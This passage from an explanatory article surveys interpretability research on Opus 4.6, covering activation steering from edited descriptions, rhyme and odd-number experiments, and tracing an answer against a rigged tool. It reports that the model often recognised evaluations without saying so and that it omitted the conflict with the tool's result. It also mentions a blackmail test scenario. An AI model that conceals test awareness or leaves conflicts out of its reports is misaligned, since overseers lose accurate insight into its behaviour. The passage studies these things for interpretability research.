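For the autoencoder, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited the description and used the edit to change the model. Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet whose first line ended with "grab it", and it usually chose "rabbit" as the rhyme. At the end of the first line, the description already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "carrots" to "cheese" and "habit" to "house". They passed both descriptions through the reconstructor and took the difference between the two outputs, $\Delta$. Then they added it to the model's own activation at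 that point:

$$h \rightarrow h + \alpha \lVert h \rVert \frac{\Delta}{\lVert \Delta \rVert}$$

Here $\alpha$ sets the strength of the change. The steering worked about half the time. When the change was strong enough, the model stopped writing "rabbit" and most often ended its lines with "mouse" or "house", although some of the lines were odd.

This could have worked simply by making the word "mouse" more likely. A second experiment avoids that problem. The researchers asked the model for a random odd number, while its instructions contained a formula that rewarded even ones. It almost always gave an even number. They then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description, an edit that contained no number for the model to copy, and steered the model with the difference. It gave odd numbers much more often than before, and more often than when they added a random vector.

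Both experiments show that differences between descriptions can be turned into changes that affect the model. They are weaker evidence that the original descriptions were accurate, because the reconstructor started as a copy of the same model and might produce an effective "mouse" direction from almost any text about mice. A useful control would edit a claim that the verbalizer had invented. If this changed the output just as much, successful steering could not be used to tell true claims from false ones.

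Researchers can also change the model's activations and check whether the description changes accordingly. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this when studying whether Opus 4.6 recognised that it was being tested. On 10 of 16 evaluations, more than 5% of transcripts had at least one description that mentioned a test, and on seven of those 10 evaluations the model never mentioned one in its own output. The researchers then strengthened or weakened a direction associated with being tested, which they had found without the autoencoder. On all six evaluations they tried, strengthening the direction made the descriptions mention testing more often, and weakening it made them mention testing less often.

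This is close to the test that the bird system lacked, because the descriptions responded to a change inside the model. But the percentages do not measure how strongly the model suspected it was being tested. In a scenario that gave the model an opportunity for blackmail, the descriptions showed less awareness than the model's own output did.

### Reading an activation and tracing a mechanism

The 2016 paper expressed hope for explanations of a network's mechanism, the steps that lead from input to output. The announcement of *Activation Oracles* calls LatentQA a "non-mechanistic approach", and the same is largely true of the autoencoders. They describe what a model represents at one point in its computation, but not how that representation formed or what later layers do with it.

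The Jacobian lens, another method that Barez and colleagues survey, comes closer to measuring influence. It estimates how a small change in an activation would affect the model's final layer, averaged over many prompts, and lists the words or pieces of words that the activation makes more likely. These can be ambiguous, since "photo", for example, could be part of "photoperiodism" or many other words.

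One Anthropic investigation combined descriptions with a method that traces causes. The researchers gave Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem with the answer 491 and a calculation tool rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 and did not mention the conflict. The autoencoder's descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer before using the tool. The researchers also built an attribution graph, which estimates how much each internal component contributed to an output. A component for numbers ending in 91, active since the model first read the problem, contributed more to the answer than one for the tool's 92.
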